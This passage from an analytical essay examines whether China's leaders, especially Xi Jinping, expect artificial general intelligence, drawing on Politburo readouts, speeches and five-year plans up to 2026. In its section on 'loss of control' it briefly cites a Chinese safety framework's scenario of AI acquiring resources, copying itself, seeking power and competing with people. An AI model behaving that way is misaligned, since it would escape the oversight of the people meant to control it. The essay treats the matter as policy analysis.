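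On 25 April 2025, almost exactly two years after the first meeting, Xi chaired another Politburo meeting on the economy. This time the leaders' instruction on AI was to speed up the AI+ initiative, according to Xinhua. The Politburo held a study session on AI that afternoon. According to the official readout, Xi spoke there of "new-generation AI", the term used in the title of the 2017 plan.

The industry ministry's competitions changed too. *关于组织开展2025年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025) lists quantum technology, atomic-scale manufacturing and clean hydrogen as the competition's future industries. General AI was gone, but so were humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, so the ministry may simply have rotated its subjects. A separate AI competition later that year, announced in *关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2025), included "AI + manufacturing" and smart products among its main directions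 but had no heading for general AI.

In early 2023 "general AI" was a convenient name for a new kind of system. By 2024 officials had more exact terms and a programme, AI+, to attach them to. If the Politburo had meant large models all along, it could drop the phrase without changing its views, so dropping it does not show that the leaders had given up on AGI.

In April 2025, the same month as the Politburo's two meetings, Shanghai publicly invited applications for a general AI programme. In March 2026, the phrase "general AI" returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan. This is evidence against the theory that Beijing had stopped using the phrase to avoid alarming Washington, since a central government trying to hide an AGI project would have had reason to prevent both.

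## Xi Jinping's remarks on AI from 2018 to 2025

Xi's own remarks are better evidence of what he thinks than collective texts such as plans and Politburo readouts, but there are few of them. The fullest are in the readouts of two Politburo study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Later in 2025 he complained that provinces were all chasing the same industries, and he explained the proposals for the next Five-Year Plan to the Central Committee.

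Neither study-session readout contains the phrase "general AI", so the evidence is the kind of technology Xi seems to have in mind. He might be describing machines that do what people do, a source of productivity, or a field in which China must not depend on foreigners.

### October 2018: the "strategic lever"

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, fifteen months after the State Council published its AI plan. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the readout, Xi said that developing a new generation of AI faster was an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition in science and technology. He also called it a strategic resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity.

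DigiChina translates 抓手 (*zhuāshǒu*) as "handhold", and Johnson translates it as "lever". Chinese officials use the word for any measure that gives them a grip on a larger task, whereas "lever" makes it sound as though AI could shift the whole balance of power. Xi also used 抓手 for urban renewal in a 2025 speech on cities, printed in Qiushi (2026). He didn't call urban renewal "strategic", so AI plainly ranked higher, but the word 抓手 itself does not imply that AI is a different kind of thing from his other priorities.

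Johnson also relies on Xi's call for scientists to charge bravely into the "no man's land" (无人区) at the frontier of AI. Xi wanted "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" in theories, methods, tools and systems, and a place for China in the front rank of theoretical research. The passage is the best evidence in the speech that Xi was interested in something beyond the AI of the day. It shows that he was willing to back research with no immediate use, which would include research on general AI. But he didn't say what he expected scientists to find in the no man's land.

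He was much more specific about AI's uses. He said China's economy was moving from fast growth to "high-quality" growth and urgently needed innovations like AI. He wanted AI in farming, manufacturing and services, and in schools, hospitals, transport, care for the elderly and policing. Like the 2017 plan, he listed cooperation between people and machines as one of AI's features. He also said AI had a "lead goose" (头雁) effect, because progress in it would pull other industries along. An article on the state media site Huanqiu later illustrated the phrase with a steel mill in Liaoning province that Xi visited in early 2025, where digital systems had raised labour productivity by 65%.

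Reports at the time presented Xi's 2018 speech as being about economic growth or self-reliance. *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (Cao, 2018), the official English-language report, led with growth. *Politburo signals more support for economy* (Bishop, 2018), written on the day of the session, said Xi wanted China to seize the commanding heights of AI and develop its own core technologies. The readout supports both accounts. Xi assumed that AI would make the whole economy more productive and that China had to master it for itself, but nothing he said depended on machines matching human abilities.

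### April 2025: chips, applications, science and risk

The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025. Under Xi it has held a study session roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), so some 50 sessions on other subjects came between the two on AI. Between those two sessions, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that impressed foreign experts.

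In Xinhua's Chinese text, Xi acknowledges that China still has weaknesses in basic theory and in key core technologies. He told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software that was 自主可控, or "independent and controllable". Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of short commentaries by specialists on the session, explains that the phrase means free of troublesome foreign dependence. "Controllable" here refers to China's control over its supplies, not to human control over AI.

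In this part of the speech, Xi most clearly treats AI as a field where China must avoid dependence. The passage is compatible with either view of AI. A country racing to build AGI would need its own supply of advanced chips, and so would one that wanted AI in every factory and feared that Washington might cut off its access to foreign chips.

Xi said China's AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications" (突出应用导向). The drafters put these words in the headline and the opening summary, from which officials learn what to remember. Xi then said China's advantages were plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many settings for using AI, and a huge market. All four would help a country spread AI through its economy. Data and a large market would also help its companies build better models, but a complete industrial system is mainly useful to a government that expects AI's value to come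 from industry.

Xi's largest claim about what AI can do concerned science. He said that China must use AI to lead a change in the paradigm of scientific research (科研范式变革) and to speed up breakthroughs in every field. This could describe specialised programs that help chemists and meteorologists, and the industry ministry had asked for research tools of that sort in its 2023 competition. Somebody who already expects AGI could also take it to mean that machines will do the work of scientists, including those who study AI.

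"Paradigm shift" is also used loosely in Chinese official writing. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute cites a March 2025 *People's Daily* article that applied it both to the limits of human wisdom and to the upgrading of traditional industries. Others had used it for changes in administrative law. Xi certainly expected AI to change how scientists work, but the phrase is too vague to establish whether he expected it to replace them.

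He also said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks and challenges. He wanted laws and ethical rules introduced sooner, and systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns until then. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, noted that leaders' texts usually give safety a sentence or two, but this readout gave it a whole paragraph. They also found precedents for the proposed systems in 2021 ethics guidelines and the February 2025 national emergency plan.

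Xi did not name a specific technology or danger, as Wagner and Zhou pointed out. Early warning and emergency response would be useful against AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks as well as against AI that nobody could control. ChinaTalk's anonymous analyst thought the wording was closest to documents that a new safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had handed out at the Paris AI summit earlier that year. One of the association's aims was to set warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. If Xi's staff borrowed from those documents, they had seen the idea that AI could threaten human survival and chose to leave it out of the readout.

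A smaller dispute concerns the source of Xi's remark that AI could be an "international public good". Singer traced the phrase to a 2024 statement by scientists worried about advanced AI. ChinaTalk's analyst replied that in that tradition the public good was AI safety, which would benefit every country. Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a passage on helping poorer countries build up their technology. The analyst is right about the context, so the remark is poor evidence that Xi had adopted those scientists' fears.

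### Tacit endorsement or applications agenda?

Johnson reads the April session as "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". He relies partly on a four-character phrase, 占领先机, which he translates as "seize the decisive opportunity". 先机 means an early opening or a head start, and the Chinese contains no word for "decisive". Other translators use "take the lead" and "seize opportunities", the latter in Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. A few lines later, Johnson renders the same phrase as "gaining the upper hand". The difference matters because the argument for a race to AGI depends on the winner's advantage being decisive. Xi wanted China to be ahead, which leaders want in many industries.

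Johnson also argues that "new-generation AI", the term Xi used, had included general intelligence since 2017, but the 2017 plan does not define the term that way.

The timing of the session is better evidence. ChinaTalk's analyst agrees that DeepSeek was the obvious reason for it, since a session that officials began preparing in January would have been ready in April. But DeepSeek's success could have persuaded Xi that Chinese companies can keep up despite chip restrictions, and not that human-level AI was within reach.

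Johnson is right that Xi cared about the frontier as well as applications, which weakens the argument of Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. She concludes in the DigiChina forum that China sees its competition with the United States as one it can win through adoption, not as a race towards an "elusive" AGI. The emphasis on applications in the headline supports her. But Xi said that gaining the advantage in AI required breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and he discussed research and chips before industry. Loke's stronger evidence is that, since ChatGPT appeared, the government had worked on market reform and on access to data and computing power instead of concentrating resources on a few chosen AGI developers.

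Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since earlier Party messages. She observed that the readout doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but also doesn't mention generative AI, large language models or agents. This weakens any inference from the absence of AGI, because the leaders certainly knew about large language models, which DeepSeek had made a subject of national pride only three months before. If the drafters could leave those out, they could also have left out AGI after a long discussion of it. Toner acknowledged that leaders might be avoiding the newer topics only in front of an outside audience.

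Costigan takes a position between Johnson and Loke. She thinks policymakers tacitly support whatever ends up being called AGI, provided it is useful to the economy and has basic safeguards. The wording is consistent with this. But her claim is about what Beijing would tolerate, and a government can tolerate a technology without expecting it to arrive soon.

ChinaTalk's analyst called the session "a continuation of ambiguity". Xi gave AGI no particular emphasis, and his long list of tasks rules out a single technological goal. But the analyst thought Xi's plans for computing power and data pointed towards the kind of national mobilisation that a push for general intelligence would need. The verb in the sentence on computing power is 统筹 (*tǒngchóu*), to plan as a whole, which officials use constantly and which can mean stopping wasteful building as easily as building more. Xi also said that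 companies should lead the innovation system, which Geopolitechs took to be the top leadership's first explicit endorsement of that approach. This would be an odd instruction from a leader preparing a state-run AGI project.

The analyst's description fits the wording best. The readout is good evidence that Xi wanted China to lead in both AI research and AI use. It contains nothing about how capable he expected AI to become, or when.

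### How to compare readouts

A study session lasts about two hours, but its readout takes only a few minutes to read. It omits the lecture, the lecturer's recommendations, and everything the other members said in the discussion. It paraphrases Xi, so readers cannot tell which points he pressed hardest or what reasons he gave. The April 2025 readout names no company or rival country, although everyone present must have been thinking about American chip controls.

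The readout's drafters are also writing instructions for officials and institutions. In May 2025 Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made the readout compulsory reading for all staff and students. According to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong provinces held special meetings to carry out the leadership's instructions on AI, and Zhejiang's Party secretary promised a new computing power system. These readers would have little use for a forecast of human-level machines, so the drafters might omit one whether or not Xi believed it.

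A single phrase in a readout is weak evidence, because officials often copy approved wording from one document to the next. A change between two readouts on the same subject is more informative, because it may reflect what the leaders learned in between. The table compares the readouts.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Healthy development" of AI | Self-reliance, applications, "healthy and orderly" development |
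| Frontier research | "No man's land"; "transformative and disruptive breakthroughs" | Breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools |
| Dependence | Core technologies in China's own hands | The same aim, with high-end chips and foundational software named |
| AI in science | Not mentioned | AI to change how research is done in every field |
| Risk | "Potential risks", in a passage on public services | "Unprecedented risks", in a paragraph of their own |
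| Other countries | Competition in science and technology | Help for poorer countries; shared rules and standards |

The 2025 readout is shorter than the 2018 one, so a phrase may have been dropped for lack of space. Additions and moves into the headline are stronger evidence than omissions, so the new passages on science and risk matter most. They suggest that Xi saw AI as more powerful in 2025, for good and for harm, than he had in 2018. Toner's emphasis on continuity understates this change.

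The language about the frontier weakened from a call to explore the unknown to an ordinary request for breakthroughs, while applications rose to the headline. If Beijing had moved steadily towards AGI over these years, as Johnson argues, the call to explore the unknown should have grown stronger, or at least survived. ChinaTalk's analyst notes that the 2018 readout had similar phrases about being guided by problems and needs, but gave them far less prominence.

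### The second half of 2025

Xi spoke about AI more bluntly that July, at a conference in Beijing on urban development. *People's Daily* quoted him on its front page as saying that when officials launch projects, "it's always the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles", and asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) connected the remarks with worries about deflation at home and trade tensions abroad. Free Malaysia Today's reprint (2025) adds that regions flooding the same sectors were fuelling overcapacity. In Qiushi's text of the speech, Xi also told cities to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition".

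Here Xi treats AI as an industry in which China can build too much, like electric cars. The remark is weak evidence that he didn't expect AGI. A leader who thought computing power would decide the contest with America might want as much of it as possible, but he might also want it in a few enormous centres instead of scattered across dozens of provinces competing for investment. Xi was complaining about duplication, which is wasteful under either view. The remark does show that when provincial officials talked to him about AI, he had local industrial policy in mind.

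His speech in October to the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum is more telling, because its subject was the future. The Politburo had put Xi in charge of drafting the Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, and he explained the draft to the full committee. In the Chinese text, reprinted in Beijing Institute of Technology's *2025年12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2025), a collection of study materials for Party members, he sets out seven points that he thought needed explaining, including economic targets, domestic demand, common prosperity and the balance between development and security. He does not mention AI by name in any of them.

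Xi discussed technology as part of "high-quality development". He called for self-reliance in science and for "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), the Party's term for growth based on advanced technology. He then warned that these need certain local conditions, and that officials must consider what is realistic and not all rush in at once (一哄而上). He had made the same complaint more bluntly in July.

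The proposals themselves do mention AI, in a passage that repeats the April wording about the paradigm of scientific research, so the omission doesn't mean that Xi had lost interest. He could cover only a few points, and he knew that the text would be published. Even so, he was explaining what would matter most in China between 2026 and 2030. If he had expected machines to match people in that period and settle the rivalry with the United States, he would have had good reason to raise it with the officials who would have to deal with the consequences. Instead, he talked about household consumption and reaching the income level of a mid-ranking developed country by 2035. Of all his remarks from these years, this speech is the strongest evidence against the idea that he expected AGI soon and thought it would be decisive.

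Xi discussed AI again on 28 November, at a study session on governing the internet. According to the readout, in the same collection, he grouped AI with big data as new technologies that make online life harder to govern but also provide new means of governing it. He asked for graded safety supervision and stronger protection of networks and data. He focused on disorder online, whereas in April he had not specified what AI's "unprecedented" risks were.

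## Xi Jinping's remarks in 2026: thinking machines and loss of control

Until 2026, most of what outsiders knew about Xi's views on AI came from short official summaries. That year, state media published the full texts of four speeches in which he discussed AI or the wider group of technologies it belongs to. He spoke to officials on 20 and 30 January, to scientists on 8 July, and to foreign leaders at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In Shanghai he asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think, and he called for measures to prevent loss of control. This is the closest he has come in public to the worries of people who expect AGI.

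### January: a shrinking population and six future industries

On 20 January Xi spoke to ministers and provincial leaders about the coming Five-Year Plan at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, quotes him as calling AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and reports that he compared it with the industrial revolution and the early internet. Neither the Chinese for "epoch-making" (划时代) nor the comparisons appear in the edited text that Qiushi published on 30 April. The Post may have used a different official account, or Qiushi's editors may have cut the passage. Even if Xi did use the phrase, it is weak evidence that he expects AGI, because steam power and the internet also began new eras without matching human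 intelligence.

The passage that Qiushi did print is more informative. Xi told officials to watch for changes in a few key factors, such as the technological revolution "represented by artificial intelligence" and China's shrinking, ageing population. He said the technological revolution was producing new ways of working, learning and living, along with "some potential hidden dangers". He also said such factors were closely connected, but he didn't suggest that AI might make up for the loss of workers. He asked for research into better policies for the new population trends. If Xi expected AGI within a few years, he would have had good reason to mention it here, since it would change how a shrinking workforce affects the economy.

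Xi also repeated his complaint from the previous year about officials who all rush into the same new industries. He told them to compare the cost of new infrastructure with its returns, and warned that building too far ahead of need would be wasteful.

Xinhua's readout of the speech, which the Beijing Municipal Education Commission's *2026 年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026) reprints for officials to study, does not mention AI. It keeps the phrase "new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation" but drops the words that made AI the leading example. Outsiders can seldom compare a readout with the speech behind it. This readout left out Xi's only direct remarks on AI, so the absence of AGI from the 2018 and 2025 study-session readouts is weaker evidence than it seems.

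Ten days later the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, according to *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), a translation published by the American think tank CSIS. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), Xi picked out six fields for the next five years: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI that controls a physical body, such as a robot), and sixth-generation mobile networks. He did not use the ordinary Chinese term for AI in the speech.

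In the Chinese text of the same speech, printed in Qiushi, Xi asks for systems to monitor technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, so that the state can prepare for new kinds of risk such as "technology out of control" (技术失控), breaches of ethics and abuse of data. He had asked for the same systems for AI in April 2025, but this time he wanted them for all six fields. In those fields, "out of control" could describe an engineered microbe that escapes from a factory as well as a robot that ignores its operator, so the phrase is not evidence of any particular belief about how intelligent machines will become.

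Xi also wanted the Politburo to control the pace. He said China should do the easier things first and stop local governments from launching fashionable projects and "burning money". He ended by telling officials to study new technology, because leaders who did not understand it would be like the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant.

### 8 July: scientists and the "double-edged sword"

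In July Xi spoke to about 4,300 people in Beijing at a meeting that combined the national science awards with assemblies of the country's two main academies and its association for science and technology (Xinhua, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation*, 2026). Hubei Daily (2026) printed the whole speech. Xi described AI in more technical detail than he had in January, saying that it relied on data, computing power and algorithms, and on advances in neuroscience, cognitive science, computer science and mathematics. He was listing the foundations of existing AI, so the mention of neuroscience doesn't necessarily show an interest in human-like machines, although the vice minister Li Meng had said in 2017 that strong AI would need a breakthrough in brain science. Xi then described AI's features, including cooperation between people and machines, which he had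 also mentioned in 2018.

Xi told the scientists to work with companies, make research "application-oriented" and take scientific questions from industry. People's Daily Online's *Scientists vow quicker path to applications* (2026) reports that leading scientists responded by promising to turn research into production faster. Xi gave 2035 as the date for China to become a leading country in science and technology. He listed AI alongside quantum technology and the life sciences among the frontier fields for major state projects, without singling out AI.

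The last of his six tasks was to strengthen the governance of ethics and safety. He said AI and other frontier technologies were developing quickly and were increasingly a "double-edged sword". He asked for ethical standards for AI and the life sciences, and again for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He did not use the phrase "loss of control", although the people who would have to keep powerful AI under control were in the audience. He first used it about AI nine days later, when speaking to foreign guests.

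### 17 July: what Xi said in Shanghai

The World AI Conference is China's largest annual AI event. It began in 2018, but Xi had never attended in person before 2026. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that he spoke shortly after Trump accused China, in a national broadcast, of a huge theft of election data. Xi's audience included the presidents or prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the secretary general of the United Nations. He was therefore presenting China as a responsible leader in AI while Washington was attacking it.

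In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) began by saying that the steam engine started industrial civilisation, electricity lit up modern society, and the internet connected the world. He then put four questions to humanity, the first about thinking machines. The official English translation is mostly accurate, but it differs from the Chinese in ways that matter here.

| Chinese | Close translation | Official English |
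|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ | When machines begin to think, how should humanity get along with them? | How to get along with thinking machines? |
| 人工智能应当成为人类的可信工具 | AI should become a trustworthy tool of humanity | AI should be a trusted tool for humanity |
| 内生和衍生风险 | Risks that arise inside AI and risks that follow from it | inherent and secondary risks |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | Safe, reliable and controllable | safe, secure and controllable |
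| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | The more promptly we must improve measures to prevent loss of control | constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control |

The English version of the question implies that thinking machines already exist. The Chinese "when machines begin to think" could refer to the present or to a future event, and the future reading could be taken as a forecast of AGI. Xi's other three questions make that reading less likely, because they describe things that were already happening. He asked about safety when algorithms take part in decisions, governance when technology challenges ethics, and fairness when the gap between rich and poor countries keeps growing. The question about thinking probably also describes the AI of 2026, in the loose sense in which people say that a chatbot "thinks".

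Xi's sentence on loss of control uses a "the more… the more" construction in Chinese that the translation leaves out. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their safeguards. He therefore thought that the danger would grow as the technology improved, which is a stronger claim than a general call for caution. But he put no limit on that progress and did not estimate where it would lead.

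The phrase "trusted tool" doesn't quite show that Xi holds the modest view, because he was saying what AI *should* become, and people who fear that AI will be much more than a tool say the same thing. His comparisons with steam, electricity and the internet are better evidence. He said that each transformed production and daily life and raised the economy to a new level, and he did not suggest that AI would be different in kind. People who expect AGI usually argue that it would be, because earlier technologies did not invent their own successors.

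The rest of the speech fits the comparisons. Xi called AI a new engine of world growth that was moving from the "digital world" into the "physical world". He praised the AI+ initiative and said that the core industries of China's "smart economy" were now worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The 2017 plan set 1 trillion yuan as the 2030 target for the core AI industry, although the two categories may not cover the same companies. He offered poorer countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

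Xi said that people must use humanity's common values to shape "the values of AI". This looks like a reference to alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match those its makers intend. But the remark comes from a passage about protecting the world's cultures, where the worry is that AI will spread one country's outlook to everyone else.

Xi also encouraged companies and countries to share AI openly. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, found this notable because open-source models become riskier to release as they grow more powerful. Developers cannot recall a model after publishing it for anyone to download. Someone who thought AGI was close and would decide the contest with America would hesitate to give rivals the models leading up to it, and someone who thought AI might soon escape human control would hesitate to release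 such models at all. Xi's support for openness is therefore evidence that he holds neither belief. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese models, so this support may not last.

The phrases "general AI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the full text of this speech or of the other three. Summarizing therefore can't explain their absence, although editors can change a full text too. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official English summary, keeps the question about thinking machines and the call for human control, but omits "trusted tool", the steam engine and "loss of control". Its drafters cut the strongest lines for both sides of the argument, so they probably weren't trying to hide either belief. The full speech was also easy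 to find, as People's Daily (2026) printed it in its overseas edition the next day. The first heading in Xinhua's (2026) long feature on the speech was about AI as an engine of world growth.

### What "loss of control" could mean

失控 (loss of control) is an everyday Chinese word that can describe a car or an epidemic. When Chinese officials talk about control of AI, they can mean several things. In DigiChina's forum, Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An official might therefore call an AI system "controllable" because censors can supervise its output, because hackers can't break into it, or, as in Xi's remarks on chips in April 2025, because China doesn't depend on foreigners for it.

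None of these fits the Shanghai speech very well. Xi spoke of *human* control, a strange way to describe either the Party's authority over online speech or China's independence from foreign suppliers. He listed "abuses and malicious use" separately in the same sentence, so he seems to have meant more than criminals or hackers using AI. Arcesati concludes that he probably meant AI systems "running afoul", and believes this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She also thinks his phrase about risks arising inside AI could show a growing worry that systems will behave unpredictably.

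A system can behave unpredictably without being as capable as a person. The theme of the 2026 conference was AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking travel, writing software or paying bills. An agent with access to a company's accounts could do serious damage by misunderstanding an instruction. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended sessions on whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to disposal. China's internet regulator also published an initiative on governing agents at the conference. Officials who had spent months on such problems could easily have put "loss of control" into Xi's speech without thinking of AGI.

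The phrase also has a stronger meaning in earlier state documents. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had already asked developers in October 2023 to keep AI under human control at all times, a request he repeated in the Shanghai speech nearly three years later. In September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI's risks and recommends responses. The committee did not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources and copy itself without human help, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. A revised version in September 2025 added preventing loss of control to the framework's basic principles.

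These documents are the best support for a strong reading of Xi's words. If his speechwriters took the phrase from the framework, they took it from experts who had already considered machines that compete with human beings. But those experts listed this danger among many others, including bias and leaks of personal data, and did not say when in the future it might arise. Xi himself did not describe such machines. Arcesati doubts that he had them in mind, and says it is unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. She notes that an essay published in Qiushi the day before the speech focused more on preserving human judgement and power.

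### From fear to expectation

Xi's concern about losing control of AI is weak evidence that he expects AGI. A badly supervised agent could escape human control while being far less capable than people. Governments also prepare for disasters they don't expect in any given year, such as pandemics and nuclear accidents, because the harm would be enormous. If Xi believed there was a 5% chance of human-level AI escaping control by 2040, he would have good reason to ask for safeguards now, even though he didn't expect it to happen.

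Xi's mention of loss of control is weak evidence that he expects AGI, since someone who expects AGI is more likely to talk about losing control of it than someone who thinks AGI is impossible. But by 2026 the phrase was already in China's safety documents, and a speechwriter for a leader with no opinion on AGI could have used it too. The remark slightly raises the probability that Xi accepts the third of the four claims, that AGI will arrive at some point. It is almost no evidence for the fourth, that AGI will arrive within years and settle the rivalry with the United States. If he believed that the winner would dominate everyone else, he would have to fear both loss of control and an American AGI that stayed perfectly under control.

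Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explains Xi's words differently in the same forum. She argues that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose systems on which others build products) as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind. By July 2026 those models were approaching the frontier. China also wanted to lead the world's discussion of AI, which meant engaging with the fears of foreign governments and scientists. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful" change in Xi's position on safety, because leaders had usually mentioned it near the end of earlier speeches or in a sentence with other subjects. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

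The order of events partly supports the diplomatic explanation. Xi spoke of a double-edged sword to Chinese scientists and of loss of control to foreign leaders. But he had already warned the Politburo in January about technology out of control, when he had no need to impress foreigners. He probably worries that AI systems will behave in ways their makers did not intend, and he knows that saying so abroad helps China's reputation.

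New rules would be better evidence of how seriously Xi takes the danger. Lu notes that China still concentrates on the safety of applications and places only modest requirements on foundation models. A government that feared its most advanced models might escape control would need to test them for dangerous abilities before release. Schaefer expects more testing of this kind. Arcesati suggests watching whether Xi's speech leads to more technical research on safety or to tighter regulation of the industry, which could equally serve political control.

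## The AI+ initiative and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Between Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 and his speech in Shanghai in July 2026, the leadership issued three texts that turned its AI policy into tasks for officials. The State Council published its opinions on the AI+ initiative in August 2025. The Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan that October, and the national legislature adopted the plan itself in March 2026. Of the three, only the plan appears to contain the phrase "general AI", in a single clause.

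Commentators disagree about what that clause means and how it fits with the many surrounding pages on applications. Some think Beijing is spreading AI through the economy instead of pursuing AGI. Others think it is doing both, or even that it is spreading AI partly to reach AGI.

### The AI+ opinions of August 2025

In its opinions, the State Council told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It wanted large models for scientific research, companies that organise their whole business around AI, and firms that rent out models and agents. Johnson, who quotes these passages, notes that the State Council also called for "human–machine symbiosis" in governance, with agents working in public administration and security.

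The targets concern how widely people use AI. According to widespread press coverage at the time, the adoption rate of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications was to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China was to have fully entered a new stage, with an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society". A country could meet the first two targets with cheaper and more reliable versions of the phones, office software and customer-service agents of 2025. The Party has long aimed to achieve basic modernisation by 2035, so that date probably comes from the political calendar rather than a forecast about the technology.

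The boldest passage in the opinions predicts, in Johnson's translation, that AI will "drive a revolutionary leap in productive forces" and bring deep changes to "relations of production". In Marxism, productive forces are the tools, skills and knowledge with which a society makes things, and relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and work that go with them. Marx thought that steam-powered industry had changed both and given rise to a new kind of society. The passage therefore ranks AI with the steam engine in historical importance, as Xi did in Shanghai a year later.

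Officials who believe this very large claim must expect AI to change who does what work and who profits from it. But steam power did that too, so the claim alone doesn't show that they expect AGI. Some of the language dated from 2018, when Xi told the Politburo that AI was a resource for an overall leap in the country's productive forces. In 2025 the drafters called the leap "revolutionary" and added the change in relations of production.

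Johnson concludes that the State Council had in effect made "applied AGI" a benchmark for modernising the country. The wording of the opinions does not support him, because they almost certainly don't contain the phrase "general AI". Johnson quotes the Chinese phrase from several city and provincial programmes, but from the opinions he quotes only terms such as "agents" and "scientific foundation models", which he calls "AGI-adjacent". When the phrase appeared in the Five-Year Plan seven months later, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) presented it as the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. That description would be odd if the State Council had used the phrase the previous summer.

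### From the proposals to the plan

For each Five-Year Plan, the Party's Central Committee adopts proposals, which the State Council, China's cabinet, then turns into a detailed plan for the legislature to approve. The proposals for 2026 to 2030, adopted on 23 October 2025, therefore bound the State Council when it wrote the plan. They are also closer to Xi than the plan is, because he led their drafting.

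The proposals contain neither "general AI" nor "superintelligence". Their main passage on AI is in an item on "Digital China", the government's programme for digitising the economy and public services. It calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, full implementation of the AI+ initiative, and better laws and ethical rules. The Central Committee also uses competitive language about putting AI to use, telling officials to seize the commanding heights of AI's *industrial applications* (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). The item on national security also mentions AI, in a list of new fields that includes data, biology, the deep sea and the polar regions.

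The plan that China's State Council prepared from these proposals is much longer and contains much more about AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan, from 2021. In the same DigiChina forum on the plan, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. The plan devotes a chapter and a box to the AI+ initiative. It keeps the "revolutionary leap" in productive forces, but replaces the opinions' "relations of production" with 生产方式, which can mean either Marx's "mode of production" or simply "ways of producing things".

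General AI entered the text at this stage. The government's technical staff may have added it, and Xi may have had no particular interest in it. But the Central Committee's proposals had room for only a paragraph on AI, which left the planners to fill in the detail. The proposals also leave out large models and agents, which the leadership had presumably not overlooked. The sequence does show that Xi and his drafting team did not treat general AI as one of the few points about technology that the Party's own text had to include.

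### What the clause asks for

The phrase appears in the section on models and algorithms in chapter 12. The first goals in that section are faster breakthroughs in AI theory, better model architectures and more efficient training. China should then encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence, and "explore paths to the development of general AI" (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The next goals are to develop general-purpose large models and industry-specific models in parallel and to set up a system for evaluating what models can do.

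Chinese planners choose their verbs carefully because local officials use them to judge how much effort a task deserves. The table shows the wording of a few of their requests, including one unrelated to AI.

| Subject | What the planners ask for |
|---|---|
| Chips, basic software and other key technologies | "Extraordinary measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" |
| AI theory and core technology | Faster breakthroughs |
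| The AI+ initiative | Full implementation |
| A brain-inspired general intelligent system | Build it |
| AI-driven methods of scientific research | Faster exploration |
| General AI | Explore paths to its development |
| Spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren | Explore introducing them |

Planners use the verb "explore" (探索) for things they are willing to try without promising a result, such as school holidays, longer compulsory education and rules on who owns works made by AI. They wrote "speed up exploration" for AI-driven research methods but did not ask for the same urgency on general AI. The plan's language on semiconductors and machine tools is even more urgent, as if the country's future depended on them.

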